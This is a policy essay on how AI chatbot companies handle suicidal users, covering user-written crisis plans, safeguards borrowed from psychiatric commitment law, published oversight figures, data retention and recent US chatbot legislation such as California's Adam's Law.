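| Whom to tell | Maya first, then my neighbour. You can tell them that I'm suicidal and that I need someone with me. |
| Whom never to tell | My sister. |
| What may happen without my consent | If I say I'll act within a day and won't accept any help, tell Maya. If I've begun an attempt, or neither contact answers and I'm about to act, call emergency services and ask for a team without police if there is one. |
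| Changes | I can change anything at any time. If I cancel the alerts while I'm saying I'll act, wait 24 hours before that takes effect. |

The last entry is a small self-binding clause. It authorises a message to a friend, which is much less intrusive than the hospital admission a Dutch directive can authorise.

The plan can work like a joint crisis plan only if the company accepts it, and the company should tell her straight away which parts it can't promise. It might call an ambulance if she has begun an attempt, whatever she has written, and it would not keep a threat against somebody else secret. It can promise not to contact her sister itself, but it can't promise that the police or a hospital won't. Its reviewers must open the plan before they act, or the company will repeat the mistake made in the CRIMSON trial on a larger scale.

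### Four hard cases

Suppose that one night she says she will act before morning and tells the chatbot to cancel the plan. The chatbot should first ask what has changed. If Maya has moved in with the sister, there is good reason to contact the neighbour instead. If the user gives no reason and declines every offer of help, the company can follow her 24-hour clause and tell Maya. This departs from the medical rule that a capable person may always revoke, because nobody can reliably judge her capacity from text. It can be defended because the delay is short, she chose it herself, and it lets a trusted person find out more. The clause does not justify sending police merely because she cancelled. It may also lead her to end the chat, so she should hear about that risk when she decides whether to include the clause.

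The plan is more dangerous if the contact is abusive. A controlling partner might stand over her while she enters his name. People in the studies of self-binding directives worried about this kind of pressure. The chatbot should ask about contacts when she is likely to be alone, and let her remove one without the company telling him. If she removes him for her own safety, the change must take effect at once, even during a crisis, and the alert must go to the next person on the list. Someone could falsely report abuse to escape the 24-hour delay, but that does little harm if the neighbour still gets the alert. If she never removes him but has told the chatbot that he hits her, a reviewer should not alert him just because his name is on the form. Swiss law is a useful precedent because it lets doctors disregard a directive if they reasonably doubt that it was freely made.

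A fifteen-year-old could not make a self-binding directive in the Netherlands. English law is more flexible about ordinary plans. The Mental Health Act 2025 (*Help and information for patients*) allows anyone with the "capacity or competence" to make an advance choice document to do so, and competence is the usual test for children under 16. If a patient under 16 chooses someone to represent them under the Act, that person must be at least 18, according to Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*.

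A chatbot company could combine these rules. The fifteen-year-old would describe their own warning signs and preferred replies, choose which of several adults should be told first, and exclude a parent who is unsafe. The teenager could not exclude every adult if their life were in danger. Parents might be told that a plan exists but not be allowed to read it, because a teenager who expects them to read it will leave out what matters most.

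Most users will have no plan. In the French trial, only 55% of those offered a peer worker completed a directive, and an optional form in a chatbot's settings is closer to what the control group experienced. A missing plan is neither consent to an alert nor a refusal of one, and the company should not call the police sooner because it has no friend's number. The chatbot can ask the plan's main questions during the crisis, since someone who cannot face a form may still answer one question. It can ask what would help in the next hour, who could come over, and whom the user does not want involved.

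If the user is about to act and won't answer, the company must fall back on its general rules and take the mildest step likely to keep them alive. Once the crisis has passed, the chatbot can suggest writing a plan. English law requires health services to consider the particular benefit of making one in the year after a patient leaves hospital, when people still remember which responses helped and which made things worse.

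## Notice, appeal and outside oversight

A crisis plan helps only if the company follows it. A reviewer might overlook the 34-year-old woman's instructions and write to her sister, or send police to her door because she had pasted a short story into the chat. A detained patient can usually learn why the hospital is holding her, get help objecting, and appeal to someone outside the hospital. A chatbot user has almost none of these protections, though some companies and legislatures have begun to provide a few.

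### Six safeguards from commitment law

The most detailed new rules are in Adam's Law, a California statute on children and companion chatbots, named after Adam Raine. The governor signed it in September 2026, and its main duties take effect in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. The table compares the main safeguards of commitment law with what a chatbot user would need.

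| Safeguard | For a detained patient | For a chatbot user | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word of the detention and of the patient's rights | A message before or soon after the company acts | OpenAI, before it alerts a trusted contact; Adam's Law, when a company alerts a parent |
| Reasons | The facts said to justify detention | The messages that caused concern and how the reviewer read them | No company is known to |
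| Advocate | A lawyer or an independent advocate | Someone outside the company who can see the file and argue for the user | No company is known to |
| Hearing | A judge or tribunal who can order release | A person who did not make the decision and can reverse it | OpenAI and Anthropic, but only for closed accounts |
| Periodic review | Detention ends unless someone renews it | Flags that expire unless someone renews them | OpenAI, in part, since ChatGPT's safety summaries count only for a limited time |
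| Inspection | Officials who visit wards and read records | Auditors who read a sample of flagged conversations | Adam's Law, in part, through audits due by 2029 |

The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill of 2026, included some of these safeguards but not others. Under the version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a chatbot would have warned the user after a first "credible crisis expression". After a second within 72 hours, it would have stopped replying until an employee had read the messages, chosen what to do and recorded why. The user would therefore have had notice and a human decision, but no appeal, and the bill forbade the company to give users any assessment of their risk. An earlier version had limited the pause to 20 minutes. The later one set no deadline for the review, whereas California gives a hospital 72 hours to evaluate someone.

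The technology industry opposed the bill for other reasons. CCIA (2026), a trade association, objected that human review and reporting could endanger users' privacy, and that the definition could include people who were not in crisis. The bill's author cancelled its last committee hearing in June, and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists it as inactive.

European law offers somewhat more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain a copy of their data. It also lets them contest significant decisions that software makes alone, though a company can avoid this by having staff make the decision. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules, but chatbots may not count as hosting services. Neither law guarantees that a company will tell users before it calls the police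 about them.

### How much protection each step needs

Nobody could hold a hearing every time a chatbot shows a phone number. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the United States Supreme Court set out a way to decide how much procedure a decision deserves. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Court compared three things:

- the private interest at stake
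- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far a further safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a hearing later and recover the money if he won. The constitutional rule binds only governments, but a private company can ask the same questions.

In one mild form of override, a company sends a user's messages to a different model from the one she picked because its software detects distress. She loses little. The software will often misjudge how much danger she is in, but a one-line notice with a button for reporting mistakes would be inexpensive and would let the company track how often this happens. The mistakes do too little harm to justify the expense of an appeal panel for millions of such switches.

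Calling the police is at the other extreme. The user may lose her privacy, her liberty and perhaps her job. In the earlier example of a million users, software and one reviewer left 81 true cases and about 500 false ones. Suppose a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first one's opinion, keeps 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. Suppose also, as before, that each wrongful police visit does a quarter as much harm as a justified one does good.

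| Procedure | True cases | False alarms | Share correct | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 500 | 14% | 81 − 500/4 = −44 |
| Two reviewers | 73 | 100 | 42% | 73 − 100/4 = 48 |

With these invented figures, the second reading turns a harmful policy into a useful one. At ten minutes a case, it would take about 97 hours, which is little work for a company with a million users. It would also wrongly screen out eight people who were in danger, so the chatbot would have to keep talking to them. The company should skip the second reading when someone has already begun an attempt, because a ten-minute delay might be fatal.

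A review afterwards is still worthwhile. Within a few days, the company could tell the user what it sent and to whom, and have someone who wasn't involved in the decision examine it. If the report was wrong, the company should ask the police to correct their records. But while a later review could have restored Eldridge's money, it can't undo a night on a locked ward, so most of the protection has to come before the call.

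The reviewer must also be free to disagree. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the *Mathews* test to children whose parents had placed them in psychiatric hospitals. It required a neutral decision-maker but allowed a hospital doctor to fill that role. A chatbot company could use its own staff as reviewers, but they would share the company's fear of being blamed for a death. Outsiders should therefore check a sample of their decisions.

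Other steps need an intermediate level of procedure. When a company closes an account, the user may lose the only place where they confide, so the company owes them reasons and an appeal. Before the company alerts a parent or friend, a reviewer should check whether the conversation suggests that the parent or friend is dangerous, and the user should see what the alert will say. A banner that the user can dismiss needs no procedure.

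The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test leads courts to value procedures almost entirely for their accuracy and to neglect the dignity of taking part. Charles Lidz's research on hospital admissions supports him, since patients felt less coerced when staff had listened to their side. Asking a user for her side of the story before calling the police is therefore worthwhile, even if the company still calls.

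### What counting did for restraint

Procedures protect individuals one at a time, but hospitals reduced the use of force across whole wards partly by counting it. Nobody had kept a national count of deaths connected with restraint or seclusion (shutting a patient alone in a room) when, in 1998, the *Hartford Courant*, an American newspaper, documented 142 over a decade.

Pennsylvania's state hospitals had already begun to use seclusion and restraint less often. In 2005 Gregory Smith and colleagues reported that seclusion fell from 4.2 episodes per 1,000 patient-days in 1990 to 0.3 in 2000. In a hospital with 300 patients, that would be a fall from more than one episode a day to about one every 11 days. Mechanical restraint fell from 3.5 episodes per 1,000 patient-days to 1.2, and its average length fell from 11.9 hours to 1.9. The researchers compared staff injuries only between 1998 and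 2000, and found no significant change.

The hospitals tracked every episode, but they also changed their policies, improved staffing and created response teams. Newer antipsychotic drugs arrived during the same decade. Without comparison hospitals, we can't tell how much the counting contributed. The counts can also be misleading if staff replace restraint with something nobody records, such as heavier sedation.

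The association of American state mental health directors turned this kind of experience into the Six Core Strategies: leadership, use of data, staff training, prevention tools, roles for former patients, and a debriefing after every incident. In 2014 Dow Wieman and colleagues reported on 43 hospitals that had tried them. In the 28 that fully implemented the programme, the share of patients secluded fell by 17% and the share restrained by 30%. This study, too, compared rates before and after, and hospitals that fully implement a programme may be better run in other ways.

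A small Finnish trial, reported by Anu Putkonen and colleagues in 2013, provides firmer evidence. It randomly assigned two high-security wards to the strategies and two to usual care. Time in seclusion or restraint fell from 110 to 56 hours per 100 patient-days on the wards using the strategies and rose from 133 to 150 on the others, and violence did not increase. Four wards is a very small sample, but the result makes it harder to attribute all the American reductions to new drugs or changes in the patient population.

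### Figures that companies could publish

No chatbot company publishes comparable figures. A useful set would give each number per million weekly users, so outsiders could compare large and small companies.

| Figure | What it would reveal | Who publishes it or must do so |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | How readily the software raises an alarm | Nobody; the PAUSE Act would have required it |
| Human reviews | How many flags staff reject, and how long they take | Nobody |
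| Alerts to parents and contacts | How often the company breaks a confidence | Nobody |
| Police referrals | How often it risks the use of force | Meta, for Facebook and Instagram; Canada's Bill C-34 would require it for threats to others |
| Errors found | Wrongful alerts, and deaths or attempts the system missed | Nobody |
| Differences between groups | Whether some users face more false alarms or missed crises | Nobody |

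So far, the law requires companies to report the least informative number, which is how many crisis referrals their chatbots showed. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies with companion chatbots to report this number each year from July 2027, along with their protocols. Washington's law also requires the number of referrals, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the California bill would have counted how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Counting how often the chatbot raised the subject could have exposed a dangerous product.

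A hospital that reports less restraint has probably improved, but a change in a chatbot's referral count is harder to interpret. The count rises if the chatbot detects more people in distress, but also if it gives the same phone number ten times to someone who has declined it. Companies would also need to report what happened after the referrals, which they could learn, for example, by asking a sample of users whether they reached help.

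Differences between groups are the hardest to measure, because companies usually don't know a user's race or diagnosis, and collecting either would create a new risk. They could ask volunteers for this information, or test the system with messages that express the same distress in different dialects.

### The file and its later uses

Counting and reviewing both create records. In *Asylums*, Erving Goffman described how a patient's case file gathered discreditable incidents from the person's whole life and rarely recorded the times when they had coped well. Staff used the file to justify the commitment, although almost anyone's past contains enough such incidents to fill one.

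ChatGPT's safety summaries could have the same bias, since they record warning signs but not the times when a user felt fine. Under Adam's Law, once a company has alerted a parent to an imminent threat or knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves, it must keep the relevant conversations and the account for at least three years. This preserves evidence for a family that wants to sue, but it also keeps records of a fourteen-year-old's crisis on file until she is at least seventeen, and the law gives her no way to contest a mistaken flag.

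The same law forbids companies from selling children's chatbot data or using what children write to target advertising at them. It limits most other uses to providing the service, protecting safety and security, and meeting legal obligations. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, and adults get them only in that case.

Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, showed why such limits matter. It gave anonymised conversation data to Loris.ai, a customer-service software company that it had founded and partly owned. Crisis Text Line considered this permissible because its users had agreed to its terms of service. *Politico* reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Critics asked how someone in a suicidal crisis could meaningfully agree to a long legal document, and the service ended the sharing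 three days later.

Removing names did not resolve that objection, because people had written to get help, not to improve a sales product. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes a case involving more identifiable data, in which the online provider Cerebral improperly shared 3.1 million users' self-assessments with advertisers.

Companies could keep crisis records apart from their other data, ask users for separate consent to secondary uses once they are well, and let an independent ethics committee approve research. Training a commercial model on crisis conversations should need the same consent. A ban on every secondary use would go too far, since it would also prevent research into whether police referrals save lives.

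### What chatbot laws require

American states began by requiring referrals to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from operating a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect such statements and refer the user. Only the attorney general can enforce the New York requirement, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

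Other states followed quickly. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 with chatbot laws by June 2026 and found the same basic structure in each, with a few duties towards all users, usually including one on self-harm, and further protections for minors. There is still no federal equivalent. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children or guard against it, although the House of Representatives has passed a bill on the subject. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but has no specific rule about suicidal users.

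Adam's Law goes beyond referral. If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must connect the child directly to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's if this does not risk serious harm to the child, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the law's text lets them connect the child to a crisis line instead.

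Legislators had considered a much broader duty. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June version under which companies would have notified linked parents by default within 12 hours of any substantial risk of harm covered by the bill, including severe emotional harm. That version would have applied to far more teenagers, and the summary lists no exception for cases where a parent is dangerous.

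### Any escalation or good escalation

A company can meet the referral duty in most of these laws by showing a phone number. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested almost always showed one already, so the duty changes little for the best-known products, though it may matter more for small companion apps. The laws don't penalize a company for giving a useless referral or for repeating it until the user leaves.

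Oregon's law comes closest to requiring a good response. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546* requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot should help someone who remains suicidal after a referral. That could include asking what puts the user off calling. But according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, the law also requires the chatbot to interrupt the conversation to make the referral, as Canada's Bill C-34 would. An interruption may help if the chatbot then continues the conversation, but a cautious company could satisfy the requirement by ending it.

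Adam's Law at least recognises that an alert can do harm. A child can sue if a company breaks the rules on crisis response and the child suffers actual harm as a result, which could include a beating by a parent after an alert the company should not have sent. However, the exception for danger at home is missing from a separate section, which requires a company that learns a child has seriously harmed themselves to tell a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so.

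Lawsuits still mostly push companies towards escalation. Bereaved parents can point to a death and to messages that the company ignored. A user who lost a week's wages after a needless police visit has a smaller claim and may never learn what prompted the visit. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal duty of care, which would make companies take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. If legislators made clear that this includes foreseeable harm from alerts, the duty would discourage both failures to act and needless alerts. But damages deter a company only while it can pay them. Character.AI, which faced claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its technology may stay in use under licence.

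Kaveladze and colleagues propose shielding companies that follow agreed guidelines. This could help if the protection depended on procedure. A company would qualify if it had a second person read the case, recorded its reasons and told the user afterwards, whether or not it called the police. Reviewers would then have less reason to call just to protect their employer, though a company might still follow the steps mechanically.

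### The part former patients play

Bereaved families have influenced these laws more visibly than former patients have. A California State Senate press release says that the lawmakers who wrote Adam's Law worked side by side with families and children's advocates, and no chatbot law is named after someone harmed by a needless rescue. Bereaved families know firsthand what can happen when a warning is missed, while people whom police have taken to hospital know about the harm of intervening needlessly.

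Companies have begun to consult people who have been suicidal. People with this experience were among the more than 50 participants in Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York. But Saltz and Leibowicz list external oversight as outside the workshop's scope, and the workshop did not initially focus on enforcement or liability. Participants could therefore discuss how a chatbot should reply, but not who should check the company's decisions. Pendse and colleagues' proposals include ways for users to seek recourse, which would give former patients something more definite to help design.

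Psychiatry offers stronger models. A 1986 US law funds an agency in every state to investigate abuse and neglect of people with mental illness. At least 60% of each agency's advisory council must be people who have used mental health services, or their relatives. The Six Core Strategies also gave former patients paid jobs on the wards, which could include talking with a patient after a restraint about what had happened and what might have prevented it.

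A chatbot company could do the same after each police referral, with the user's permission. It could also pay a panel of people who have been in crisis to read anonymised cases and advise on thresholds, and publish both the advice and its response. Panel members would disagree about force. Some former patients believe it saved their lives, and others, like Judi Chamberlin, reject it entirely, so a company that chose only one group could get whatever answer it wanted. Neither group can speak for people who died, which is a good reason to include bereaved relatives.
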